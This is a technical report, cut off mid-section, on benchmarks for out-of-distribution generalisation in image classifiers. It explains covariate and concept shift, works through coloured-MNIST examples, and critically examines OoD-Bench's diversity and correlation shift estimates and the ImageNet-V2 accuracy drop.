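# Benchmarks for out-of-distribution generalisation in vision: telling covariate shift from concept shift, and what the results show

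## Covariate shift, concept shift and the test setting

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Developers usually fit a classifier to a set of labelled images, then measure its accuracy on held-out images from the same collection. Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability to keep that accuracy on images unlike those in the collection, such as images from another hospital or country, or drawings when the training images were photographs. Classifiers are often less accurate on such images, and benchmarks for out-of-distribution generalisation measure the size of the drop and whether some training methods lead to a smaller one.

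The ordinary test hides this loss because its training and test sets are deliberately made similar, while the images a classifier receives in use are not shuffled to match its training set. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The handwriting came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled it so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. This shuffling also destroyed the information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

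### Covariate, concept and label shift

Write X for the image and Y for its label. A labelled dataset is a sample from a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of each image together with each label. A distribution shift is any difference between that joint distribution in training and in testing. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

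P(X) is the distribution of images, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the image. P(Y) is the frequency of each class, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of images within each class.

Under **covariate shift**, P(X), the distribution of inputs (which statisticians call covariates), changes, but P(Y|X) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. The images look different, but a cartoon of a cat still has the label "cat". *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) credits the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

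Under **concept shift**, P(Y|X) changes. Suppose two hospitals grade eye scans, and the second applies a lower threshold for "diseased". The same scan then has different label probabilities at the two hospitals, and a classifier cannot determine from the pixels which hospital's threshold applies.

**Label shift** is a change in the class frequencies P(Y). Pneumonia might appear in 5% of chest X-rays from a screening programme and 40% of those from an emergency ward, while looking the same in both. Papers also call this "prior probability shift" or "target shift", usually adding the condition that P(X|Y) stays fixed.

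These categories can overlap. Take a blurred photograph that is equally typical of cats and of dogs. If the training set has as many cats as dogs, the probability of "cat" given that photograph is 0.5. If the test set has four cats for every dog, it is 0.8. The label shift has changed P(Y|X), although the definition of a cat is the same. If instead every image allows only one label, adding cats changes P(X) and P(Y) but neither P(X|Y) nor P(Y|X), so the same change counts as both label shift and covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out this overlap in the usual definitions and notes that requiring P(X|Y) to change under covariate shift would remove it.

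Benchmarking is simpler when each class has the same frequency in the training and test data. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) assumes no label shift of this kind, and notes that reweighting the samples can make a dataset fit the assumption.

Definitions of concept shift also differ in strictness. *SHIFT15M* (2021) requires only that P(Y|X) differ. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) also requires P(X) to stay the same, and gives noisy labels as the example. The looser definition is more useful for images, where P(X) nearly always changes too, and this report uses it from here on.

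A different use of the words causes more confusion. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use "concept shift" and "semantic shift" for classes that first appear at test time, as when a dog-and-cat classifier meets a fox. Their formula is the familiar one, a change in P(Y|X), but the situation is another. The right answer is not on the classifier's list, and the best it can do is decline to answer. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, define semantic shift outright as training and test label sets with no member in common. Spotting a fox is a detection problem, and a good score on it is no evidence that a classifier labels cartoon dogs correctly. (OODBench, which tests models that handle both images and text, is a separate project from OoD-Bench, despite the name.)

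### Domains and plain training

A domain, or environment, is data collected or rendered under one set of conditions. PACS, a widely used benchmark, has four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, all showing the same seven classes. The standard protocol is to train a model on three domains and test it on the fourth, repeating this until each domain has been the test domain.

Domain generalisation means training on several domains to do well on one never seen in training. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and others on flow cytometry, a laboratory technique for measuring cells. In that paper, the predictor could use the whole unlabelled test set when labelling each item. Most later work, especially in vision, requires the predictor to label each item from that item alone.

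In two related problems, the learner can train on images from the test domain. Domain adaptation usually provides unlabelled images, and transfer learning provides some labelled ones. Access to these images makes the task easier, so a comparison must state what data each method used.

The baseline in nearly all of these studies is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is plain training. The developer pools the training examples from all domains and picks the classifier f with the lowest average loss:

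minimise (1/n) · Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

The sum runs over all n pooled examples. "Risk" means expected loss, and "empirical" means that it is estimated from a sample. Zhu and colleagues use a slight variant that averages within each domain first, so that a small domain counts as much as a large one. The two versions are equal when the domains are the same size. Neither version gives the classifier the domain an image came from.

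Researchers disagree somewhat about what to aim for on unseen domains. Arjovsky and colleagues want the lowest risk in the worst environment of a large set, including unobserved ones. Zhu and colleagues want the lowest average risk over randomly drawn domains, which a tester estimates by averaging the errors on held-out domains. A method can do well by one standard and badly by the other. The results in published benchmark tables are mostly closer to the average-risk standard.

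### Spurious features and support

Minimising the pooled loss favours any feature that helps to predict the label, even one unrelated to the object. A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data without determining it. In the standard example, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can reach a low training error by classifying the images by landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, cite a medical case in which models for detecting COVID-19 from chest radiographs relied on where the data came from rather than on the lungs.

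Training data from several domains can show which correlations are unstable. If 80% of the cows stand on pasture in one country and 90% in another, the link between grass and cows is strong but varies by country, while the features that make the animal a cow are the same in both. Pooling the two sets discards the information about which link varies.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs, or feature values, that it can produce. Two sets of cow photographs with different proportions of grass have much the same support, while photographs and pencil sketches have almost none in common. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that, without prior knowledge, we have no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the combined support of its training environments. Ye and colleagues use two measures to separate shifts in unshared features from shifts in shared ones. Diversity shift concerns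 features that occur in only one of two environments, and correlation shift concerns shared features whose link with the label differs.

### Coloured digits: the kind of shift depends on the input

Two versions of a toy dataset illustrate these definitions. Both turn MNIST into a two-class problem, with the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and 5 to 9 as class 1, and show each digit in one of two colours, each paired with a class. In both, the colour mismatches the label in 10% of images in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. A classifier that learns this pairing and predicts from colour alone will therefore be wrong on 90% of test images.

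In CS-CMNIST, the version by Ahuja and colleagues, the shape of the digit determines the label. They draw a colour at random for each digit and then decide whether to keep the pair. In the 10% environment they keep a matching pair with probability 0.9 and a mismatched pair with probability 0.1, and in the test environment they swap the two probabilities. Overall, they keep each digit with probability one half, so the proportions of shapes and classes stay the same and only the pairing of shape with colour changes.

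For the whole image, this is covariate shift. A painted 7 always belongs to class 1, whatever its colour or environment, so P(Y|X) stays the same. P(X) changes because some combinations of shape and colour become more common and others rarer. If the classifier could see only the colour, this would be severe concept shift, because with equally common classes, the probability of class 1 given the class-1 colour is 0.9 and 0.8 in the training environments but 0.1 in the test environment. If the classifier could see only the shape, there would be no shift.

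The original Colored MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues adds a step that turns the shift from covariate shift into concept shift when the input is the whole image. They first assign the label by shape, then flip it with probability 0.25, and then choose the colour to match the flipped label, with a mismatch rate of 10%, 20% or 90%. Colour therefore contains information about the label that shape lacks, because it partly records whether the label was flipped.

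Bayes' rule gives the probability that an image belongs to class 1 when both its shape and its colour indicate class 1. There are two ways for such an image to arise. Either the label was not flipped (0.75) and the colour matches it, or the label was flipped (0.25) and the colour mismatches it. With mismatch rate p:

P(Y = 1 | shape 1, colour 1) = 0.75(1 − p) / [0.75(1 − p) + 0.25p]

For p = 0.1 this is 0.675 / (0.675 + 0.025) = 0.964. For p = 0.9 it is 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.225) = 0.25. P(Y|X) has therefore changed, since the same image is almost certainly class 1 in the training environment and probably class 0 in the test environment.

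| Probability of class 1, given | 10% mismatch (training) | 20% mismatch (training) | 90% mismatch (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CS-CMNIST** | | | |
| Shape 1, either colour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour 1 alone | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Original Colored MNIST** | | | |
| Shape 1 and colour 1 | 0.964 | 0.923 | 0.25 |
| Shape 1 and colour 0 | 0.25 | 0.429 | 0.964 |
| Shape 1 alone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Colour 1 alone | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

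In the original dataset, the best rule in both training environments is to guess the class that the colour indicates, even when the shape indicates the other class. This rule is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment, where the best rule is to guess the opposite class. A classifier that uses shape alone is right 75% of the time in all three environments.

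A rule that does not take the environment as an input cannot exceed 75% accuracy in both the 10% and the 90% environments. In an equal mix of the two, colour matches the label half the time, so it carries no information about the label, and no such rule can average more than 75%.

The 2019 experiments used small fully connected networks, and the results were close to these calculated values. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in testing. The training figure is a little above the 85% that colour alone would give on average, presumably because the networks memorised some of the noise. Networks trained only on greyscale digits scored 73.0% on the test environment, close to the 75% ceiling. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method the paper introduced, scored 66.9% on the same environment. IRM is designed to learn features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training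 environment.

Two other papers address the same dependence on the input. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) measures concept shift on Colored MNIST and two variants, and finds that it is zero only for representations that contain the digit or nothing at all. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) considers in general whether covariate shift still holds when the covariates carry less information. In CS-CMNIST it does not, since dropping the shape from the input turns covariate shift into concept shift.

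This probably also explains a disagreement over labels. Ahuja and colleagues present CS-CMNIST as a covariate-shift dataset, while *Joint covariate-alignment and concept-alignment* (2022) describes both coloured datasets as having concept shift, and CS-CMNIST as also having covariate shift. Both descriptions can be correct if one refers to the whole image and the other to its colour. A claim that a dataset "has concept shift" is incomplete unless it specifies what the label distribution is conditioned on.

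### Whether one rule can be right everywhere

Under pure covariate shift, the most probable label for each image is the same in training and testing, so one rule can be right in both. If a classifier does badly on the test domain, a better one exists in principle, and the data or the training is at fault. Under concept shift, there may be no such rule. On the original Colored MNIST, a test accuracy of 73% is close to the highest a method can guarantee without knowing the environment. On CS-CMNIST, 73% would be a poor result because shape alone allows 100%, so reported accuracies need to be judged against the limit for each benchmark.

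Zhu and colleagues give a lower bound on how much ignoring the domain raises the error rate. They call concept shift across domains "posterior drift", and compare the best classifier that sees only the image with the best one that also receives some description of the domain. Suppose the second classifier always prefers its top label by a probability margin of at least γ. Suppose also that, for a random image and two domain descriptions drawn independently given that image, its two answers differ with probability at least ε. Then the image-only classifier's error rate is higher by at least γε/2.

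The bound applies to the original coloured digits, taking the 10% and 90% environments as equally likely. The smallest margin is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Any given image is 70% likely to come from one environment and 30% from the other, so two independent draws of its environment differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and whenever they differ the best answers conflict. The bound is therefore 0.5 × 0.42 / 2, or about 10.5 percentage points. The actual loss in accuracy is 15 points, because a classifier that knew the environment would be right 90% of the time and one that did not could reach only 75%.

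Their experiments on real data use text, where people do disagree about labels. On a sentiment dataset with many annotators, giving the model each annotator's demographic profile raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. That gain is surprisingly large for information such as age and region, and would be worth replicating. On Amazon reviews, giving the model a sample of the reviewer's other writing raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

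They expect little or no gain on the standard vision benchmarks, because one classifier should be able to label a dog correctly in both a photograph and a sketch. They offer this as an explanation for why ERM is hard to beat on those benchmarks. Ahuja and colleagues show theoretically that ERM and IRM converge on the same solution under covariate shift and need similar amounts of data, which is compatible with this explanation. In their experiments on CS-CMNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images, neither method was clearly ahead, but IRM did better on the original dataset and on two further variants in which P(Y|X) changes.

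The theory requires every environment to cover the whole range of inputs, and training on photographs and testing on sketches breaks this condition. When two domains share no images, a single correct rule exists almost trivially, because it can treat each domain's images separately. But training on one domain does not guarantee that a model will learn the part of the rule that applies to the other. A test with covariate shift can therefore still be hard, although a low score is not inevitable.

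To judge whether a real dataset involves covariate shift or concept shift, a tester can start by asking where the labels came from, which Arjovsky and colleagues discuss in a dialogue at the end of their paper. If people labelled the images by looking at them, and the labelling process was much the same everywhere, then the image causes the label and P(Y|X) is likely to be stable. If the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy on the same patient, the label did not come from the image, and its link with the pixels may well change from one hospital to the next.

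One weakness of the argument is that the same dialogue reports a contrary view of MNIST, in which the digit the writer had in mind causes the pixels. Another is that one cannot simply check P(Y|X) against the data when the domains do not overlap. No picture in PACS is both a photograph and a sketch, so the claim that its labelling rule is constant across styles rests on a judgement about how people label things. This kind of mismatch in support also causes problems for formal definitions of concept shift.

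## Measuring the two shifts with OoD-Bench

Because domains don't share images, OoD-Bench compares features instead of whole images. Ye and colleagues train a network to find features that differ between the training and test environments, then summarise the difference in two numbers between 0 and 1, the diversity shift and the correlation shift. A peer-reviewed version of their paper appeared in 2022.

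### The two definitions

The method assumes a causal model in which two groups of features, Z1 and Z2, together produce the image X, but only Z1 determines the label Y. For example, an object's shape (Z1) determines whether it is labelled an aeroplane, whatever its colour and whether it is on the ground or in the air (Z2).

Let p stand for probabilities in the training environment and q for those in the test environment. Ye and colleagues assume that every value of Z1 occurs in both environments and has the same label probabilities in both. A classifier that used only Z1 would then do equally well in both, so any difficulty must come from Z2. They divide the values of Z2 into a set S, which only one environment can produce, and a set T, which both can produce. The two measures are:

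D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Within S, one of the two densities is always zero, so D_div is the average of the share of training images whose features never occur in testing and the share of test images whose features never occur in training. If those shares are 20% and 60%, the diversity shift is 0.4.

In D_cor, the sum over labels measures how much the label probabilities for an image with feature z differ between the two environments. It is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 2 if no label is possible in both environments. The square root gives more weight to features that are frequent in both environments, so a feature that is rare in either one adds little. Ye and colleagues say other formulas were possible, but they chose this one because it gave sensible and stable results.

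OoD-Bench proves that D_div and D_cor each lie between 0 and 1. The proof also implies that their sum cannot exceed 1, so no dataset can score close to 1 on both. This is because D_div accounts for the probability mass in S, and D_cor is limited to the mass in T.

### A worked case

Suppose that every image is red or green, that the two colours are equally common, and that there are two equally common classes. In training, the probability of class 1 is 0.9 for red images and 0.1 for green ones. In testing, these probabilities are reversed. Both environments produce both colours, so the diversity shift is 0. For each colour, the square root is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, and the sum over the two labels is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Therefore:

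D_cor = ½ (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.80

Now suppose that 30% of the test images are blue, a colour that never occurs in training and has no link with the label. Red and green each make up 35% of the test images, with the same reversed probabilities as before:

D_div = ½ × 0.30 = 0.15

D_cor = ½ × 2 × √(0.5 × 0.35) × 1.6 = 0.67

Red and green are just as misleading as before, but they appear less often in the test data, so the correlation shift has fallen from 0.80 to 0.67. When two datasets differ in diversity shift, the one with the lower correlation shift does not necessarily have more reliable spurious features.

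OoD-Bench cannot detect some covariate shifts. If colour has no link with the label and the share of red images rises from 50% to 90%, P(X) has changed, but both measures are 0. A change in class frequencies, however, can produce a correlation shift even for a feature that is the same in every image. If class 1 makes up 50% of the training images and 80% of the test images, the formula gives such a feature a correlation shift of 0.30. The method therefore requires each class to have the same frequency in both environments.

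Diversity and correlation shift do not correspond exactly to covariate and concept shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a study of models for tabular data, describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, but the colour example has covariate shift and no diversity shift. CS-CMNIST, the coloured-digit dataset in which shape fully determines the label, has covariate shift for the whole image, but its colours have a correlation shift of up to 0.80.

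### The estimator

Real datasets do not come with a list of Z2 features, so the procedure has to learn them. Its steps, with the settings that Ye and colleagues used, are:

1. **Balance the data.** Draw every batch so that the two environments are equally likely, and so are all classes within each environment.
2. **Train a network to tell the environments apart.** A feature extractor turns each image into 8 numbers. A small classifier takes these numbers and the image's label, and guesses which environment the image came from. Training lasts 2,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.0003 and 32 images per environment in each batch. The extractor is a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network with 18 layers) already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For Colored MNIST it is a small fully connected network.
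3. **Keep the features.** Hold out 10% of the data, and choose the network that guesses the environment best on it. Discard the classifier, and rescale the features to zero mean and unit variance.
4. **Fit the densities.** Kernel density estimation places a small Gaussian bump on each data point and averages the bumps. Fit one density p to the training features, one density q to the test features and one density w to both sets together. Fit separate densities for each class as well.
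5. **Separate shared from unshared features.** Draw 10,000 points from w. A point counts towards diversity shift if p or q is below 10⁻¹² there, and towards correlation shift if both are above 5 × 10⁻⁴.
6. **Integrate.** At each point, divide the quantity inside the relevant integral by w, which corrects for having drawn the points from w. Average over all 10,000 points and halve the result.

The label is an input in step 2 because colour alone may not reveal the environment. In the red-and-green example, half of the images are red in both environments, but a red image probably comes from training if it is class 1 and from testing if it is class 0. Ye and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a network can tell the environments apart with the best possible accuracy only if the joint distribution of its features and the label differs between environments wherever the distribution of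 images does.

Estimating p(y|z) directly is impractical because z is continuous, so the procedure uses Bayes' rule to rewrite it as p(y) · p(z|y) / p(z). With balanced classes, p(y) is one divided by the number of classes. This value is wrong for unbalanced data, so the balancing from step 2 must also apply to the features in step 4.

Step 5 needs thresholds because a Gaussian bump never quite reaches zero, so without them no features would count as unshared. But a point counts towards neither measure if the smaller of the two densities there lies between 10⁻¹² and 5 × 10⁻⁴.

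This gap may matter a great deal in eight dimensions, where a standard normal distribution has a peak density of 1/(2π)⁴, or about 6.4 × 10⁻⁴, barely above the upper threshold. If the features were spread out like that in both environments, fewer than one point in 5,000 would count as shared, and the estimated correlation shift would be close to 0 whatever the labels were. Trained features are probably much more tightly clustered, since the estimated correlation shift is above 0 for several datasets. Even so, an estimate of 0.00 could mean either that the labels agree or that hardly any points passed the threshold, so a tester should report how many points fell into each group.

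### Published estimates

Ye and colleagues applied the procedure to eleven datasets and to a control with no shift. The values are averages over five runs with different starting weights and data splits.

| Dataset | What differs in testing | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. data | Nothing (control) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| PACS | Style of picture | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
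| Office-Home | Style of picture | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife camera | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that made the tissue slides | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and class | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
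| NICO | Link between setting and object | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.06 ± 0.05 |
| ImageNet-R | Artworks and other renditions | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

Most of the datasets have a substantial amount of only one kind of shift. Ye and colleagues argue that a new training method should therefore be tested on both groups, and they use this division in their own comparison.

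Some of the estimates are hard to believe. Office-Home, like PACS, mixes photographs with art and clip art, but its estimated diversity shift is about a fifth of that for PACS. ImageNet-R consists of renditions such as paintings and toys, yet its estimated correlation shift is larger than its diversity shift. Styles that the training and test data don't share should count as diversity shift, so either the network failed to detect the styles or many points fell between the thresholds.

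The numbers do not measure difficulty either, as Ye and colleagues themselves stress. ImageNet-A is close to zero on both measures, although its makers selected the images for being hard. Dimitriadis and colleagues found the reverse with tables of data. They used a search procedure to carve difficult, unseen regions out of 40 regression datasets, and in 12 of them both of their models still predicted well. (They also cite an extended journal version of OoD-Bench, called OoDBench+, from March 2026.)

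### Checking the estimates against known answers

Colored MNIST is a good test of the estimator because its makers control the link between colour and label. A parameter ρ sets the strength of this link. Ye and colleagues used one training environment, with ρ fixed at 0.1, and one test environment, where they lowered ρ from 0.9 to 0.1.

OoD-Bench calls ρ a correlation coefficient, but it is more likely a probability. An earlier version of the paper gives the "correlation" between a digit's shape and its label as 0.75. In this dataset, 0.75 is the probability that shape and label match, and the correlation coefficient would be 0.5. If ρ is also the probability that a colour goes with its paired class, the exact correlation shift for colour is the difference between the two values of ρ. If ρ is a correlation coefficient, the exact shift is half that difference.

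The paper compares the estimates with three existing measures, each giving a single number. Earth mover's distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of two samples after a kernel function has transformed them. The Non-i.i.d. Index, from a 2020 paper on the NICO dataset, measures the difference between a training set and a test set.

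| ρ in testing | Exact shift, colour only | Exact shift, colour and shape | OoD-Bench estimate | Non-i.i.d. Index | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 ± 0.04 | 1.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 ± 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 ± 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

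Earth mover's distance hardly changes, and maximum mean discrepancy only falls from 0.01 to 0.00. The Non-i.i.d. Index follows the correlation shift well but is still 0.39 when there is no shift. In a final test, Ye and colleagues set ρ to 0.1 in both environments and coloured the test digits blue. The Non-i.i.d. Index jumped to 10.76 and maximum mean discrepancy to 1.00, but neither number can be used to tell which kind of shift caused the change. OoD-Bench correctly attributed the change to diversity shift, which it measured at 0.93, with correlation shift at 0.00.

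The OoD-Bench estimates rise in the right order but are 10% to 20% below the exact values for colour, with 0.67 instead of 0.80 in the strongest case. The third column shows the exact values for colour and shape together, which are lower because colour partly reveals which labels were flipped. These values are within 0.02 of the estimates in every row, so the network has probably extracted the digit's shape along with its colour, and the estimator has measured the correlation shift of both together quite accurately.

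Ye and colleagues accept that the learned features may include some that determine the label, but argue that this does little harm because the link between those features and the label does not change. That is true of shape on its own, which has a correlation shift of 0. But the procedure fits its densities to all eight features jointly, and adding shape changes how strongly colour predicts the label. On CS-CMNIST, colour alone would give a correlation shift of 0.80 for the strongest pair of environments, while colour and shape together would give 0, because shape determines the label in every environment. A tester could check for this by trying to predict the label-determining feature from the eight learned features.

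Ye and colleagues also list how many images of each kind they used from NICO and CelebA, so the exact shift in the intended spurious feature is easy to calculate. Their NICO task is to tell animals from vehicles in four settings. For snow, the two training environments together contain 30 animals and 790 vehicles, while the test environment contains 90 animals and 10 vehicles. The other three settings are similarly imbalanced. The correlation shift for setting alone is 0.86, but the published estimate is 0.24. In CelebA, 1,386 of the 24,266 training images of men show blond hair, compared with half of those in the test set, and the proportions for women mirror these. This gives a correlation shift of 0.44 for gender, compared with a published estimate of 0.29.

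For Colored MNIST with its two usual training environments pooled, the exact value for colour is 0.75 and the published value is 0.55. NICO has the largest correlation shift of the three datasets by the exact values but the smallest by the published ones. The extractor may have picked up the objects themselves or missed much of the setting. The estimates are good enough to show that these datasets have correlation shift, but not to rank them.

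### Other networks, and values above 1

The result should not depend much on which network extracts the features. Ye and colleagues argue theoretically that the features converge to a single solution as the network becomes infinitely wide. They also repeated the Colored MNIST estimate with six fully connected networks of different sizes and a ResNet-18, and reported no significant differences.

The data do not quite support that conclusion. The smallest network had an average correlation shift of 0.79, and the largest fully connected one had 0.66. The published p-value for this pair is 0.70, far too high to indicate a difference. A t-test gives that value only if it combines each network's five correlation shifts with its five diversity shifts, which are all about zero. Including the zeros inflates the variance and hides the difference. A t-test on the correlation shifts alone gives a p-value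 below 0.0001.

EfficientNet-B0, from another family of convolutional networks, was less stable. Its five estimates for Colored MNIST ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 after 500 epochs of training, and from 0.79 to 0.98 after 1,000 epochs or more. Most of the later estimates exceed 0.80, the exact value for the strongest case in the sweep. An undertrained extractor can miss much of the shift, so its accuracy at predicting the environment should level off before anyone uses its features.

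On PACS, Ye and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with three sizes of EfficientNet, running each network 20 times. The measured correlation shift was close to 0 in every run, but the diversity shift varied widely.

| Network | Average diversity shift | Range | Runs above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.82 | 0.56 to 0.97 | 0 of 20 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.93 | 0.56 to 1.55 | 5 of 20 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.99 | 0.58 to 2.68 | 6 of 20 |
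| EfficientNet-B5 | 0.81 | 0.49 to 1.19 | 4 of 20 |

Diversity shift cannot exceed 1 by definition, but the estimates exceeded 1 in a quarter of the EfficientNet runs and reached 2.68 in one. The published average for Camelyon17, 1.07 ± 0.80, also exceeds this limit, and its error bar is so wide that the true value could be almost anything. The ranking of Camelyon17, Terra Incognita and PACS by diversity shift is therefore unreliable.

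The cause is most likely the division by w in step 6. The procedure fits w separately from p and q, so w can be far smaller than either at some points, and a few such points can dominate the average. A simple remedy is to draw half of the points from p and half from q, and divide by (p + q)/2 instead of w. No single point can then contribute more than 2 before the halving, so the diversity shift cannot exceed 1. This would remove one source of noise, but it would not correct poor features.

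Values below 1 can also be wrong if the dataset violates the method's assumption that the labelling rule is fixed. If two hospitals grade the same eye scans by different thresholds, the estimator would count their disagreement as correlation shift, even though no spurious feature is involved and no training method could remove the disagreement.

### Is ImageNet-V2 a case of correlation shift?

ImageNet-V2 is a set of 10,000 photographs, ten for each of 1,000 classes, that Recht and others published in 2019 as a replica of the ImageNet test set. They followed the original collection procedure closely, and the two sets look alike, but classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new one. Ye and colleagues propose that the new photographs' correlation shift of 0.49 partly explains the drop.

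They supported this reading with a small experiment. They trained models on ImageNet with plain training (ERM) and with three methods that had matched or beaten it on datasets with diversity shift, then tested them all on ImageNet-V2. Plain training had the highest accuracy at 32.4%, followed by CORAL at 31.9%, SagNet at 31.0% and RSC at 28.3%. This is weak evidence, because the gap between the top two is within the margin of error and the same order would appear if the three methods simply made models worse at classifying ImageNet photographs of any kind.

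*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) had already offered a competing account, which attributed most of the lost accuracy to the way Recht and others chose the photographs. The makers of both datasets had asked paid annotators whether each candidate image showed the class. An image's selection frequency is the fraction who agreed, and images with a high selection frequency are easier for people and classifiers. Recht and others selected new images from Flickr so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original test set.

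They had only about ten annotators per image, so each measured frequency was partly due to chance. Most Flickr candidates were poorer examples of their class than the images in ImageNet, which had already passed a filter. Among images with a measured frequency of 75%, those from Flickr were therefore more likely than those from ImageNet to have a true frequency below 75%. Matching the measured frequencies left the new images with lower true frequencies than the ImageNet images.

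Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of the problem with a simple model. In it, n annotators judge each image, and the true frequencies of the Flickr and ImageNet images follow the beta distributions Beta(α, β) and Beta(α + 1, β). A fraction n/(n + α + β) of the matched set then follows the intended ImageNet distribution, and the rest still follows the Flickr distribution. With α = β = 2, as in their illustration, 29% of the set still follows the Flickr distribution with ten annotators, and 9% with forty.

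To test the idea on the real images, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new annotators judge each one. Recht and others had reported average selection frequencies of 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNet-V2, which made the replica look slightly easier than the original. The new averages were 85.2% and 80.7%, which made it clearly harder. Both figures probably rose because the new study screened its annotators more strictly. Stricter screening cannot explain the reversal, because the annotators did not know which set an image came from. Engstrom and colleagues also found signs of the bias in the original annotations. When they repeated the matching with five annotators per image instead of ten, the loss of accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

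They then estimated how accurate the classifiers would have been if the true frequencies had matched. The average loss of accuracy was originally 11.7 ± 1.0 points, and reweighting the images by the new measurements reduced it to 5.7 points. Measurements from forty annotators are still somewhat noisy. Correcting for that noise with the jackknife, a standard statistical method for reducing bias, lowered the loss to 4.6 points, and using a fitted model of the true frequencies lowered it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The last two methods rest on different assumptions, so their rough agreement is reassuring.

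Spurious features could explain some of the remaining 3.6 points, but so could other small differences between the photographs, or models overfitting to the original test set. Correlation shift is at most a minor cause of the lost accuracy, unless it also lowers the selection frequencies, which might happen if annotators are less willing to accept an object in an unusual setting.

The estimate of 0.49 still needs explaining. The selection bias could produce some correlation shift, because less typical images have less certain labels, which breaks the assumption of a fixed labelling rule. But if the selection frequency is roughly the probability that the label is right, its fall from 85.2% to 80.7% corresponds to a correlation shift of only about 0.05.

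The small number of images per class is a more likely cause. The estimator compares the feature densities of each class, and ImageNet-V2 has only ten images for each. Random differences between two small samples can look like a real shift because the formula adds up absolute differences, which cannot cancel out. Suppose the features take a few equally likely values, and a tester draws ten images per class from the same distribution for both environments. The true correlation shift is 0, but estimating it from the counts gives 0.18 on average if the features take two values, 0.30 if they take four and 0.45 if they take eight.

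Kernel densities are smoother than counts, so the bias in OoD-Bench may be smaller than this. Office-Home, with about 60 images per class in each domain, has an estimated correlation shift of 0.00. A suitable control for ImageNet-V2 would be to run the estimator on two separate samples from ImageNet, each with ten images per class. If the result is close to 0.49, the published value is mostly noise. Until someone runs this control, ImageNet-V2 should not serve as an example of a dataset with strong correlation shift.

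## Other measures of the two shifts, and why they disagree

OoD-Bench assumes a fixed labelling rule. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) dropped this assumption. It introduced a dataset of about 232,000 photographs covering 80 kinds of object in varied settings, and compared it with older benchmarks using its own measures of covariate and concept shift. By these measures, PACS has severe concept shift, although OoD-Bench gives it a correlation shift of 0.00.

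### The NICO++ measures

Write f_tr for the true labelling function in the training domains and f_te for the one in the test domains. For any two classifiers g and h, let L_tr(g, h) be the fraction of training images on which they give different labels, and L_te(g, h) the same fraction for test images. (The definitions allow other losses, but this one is the easiest to interpret.) The measures are:

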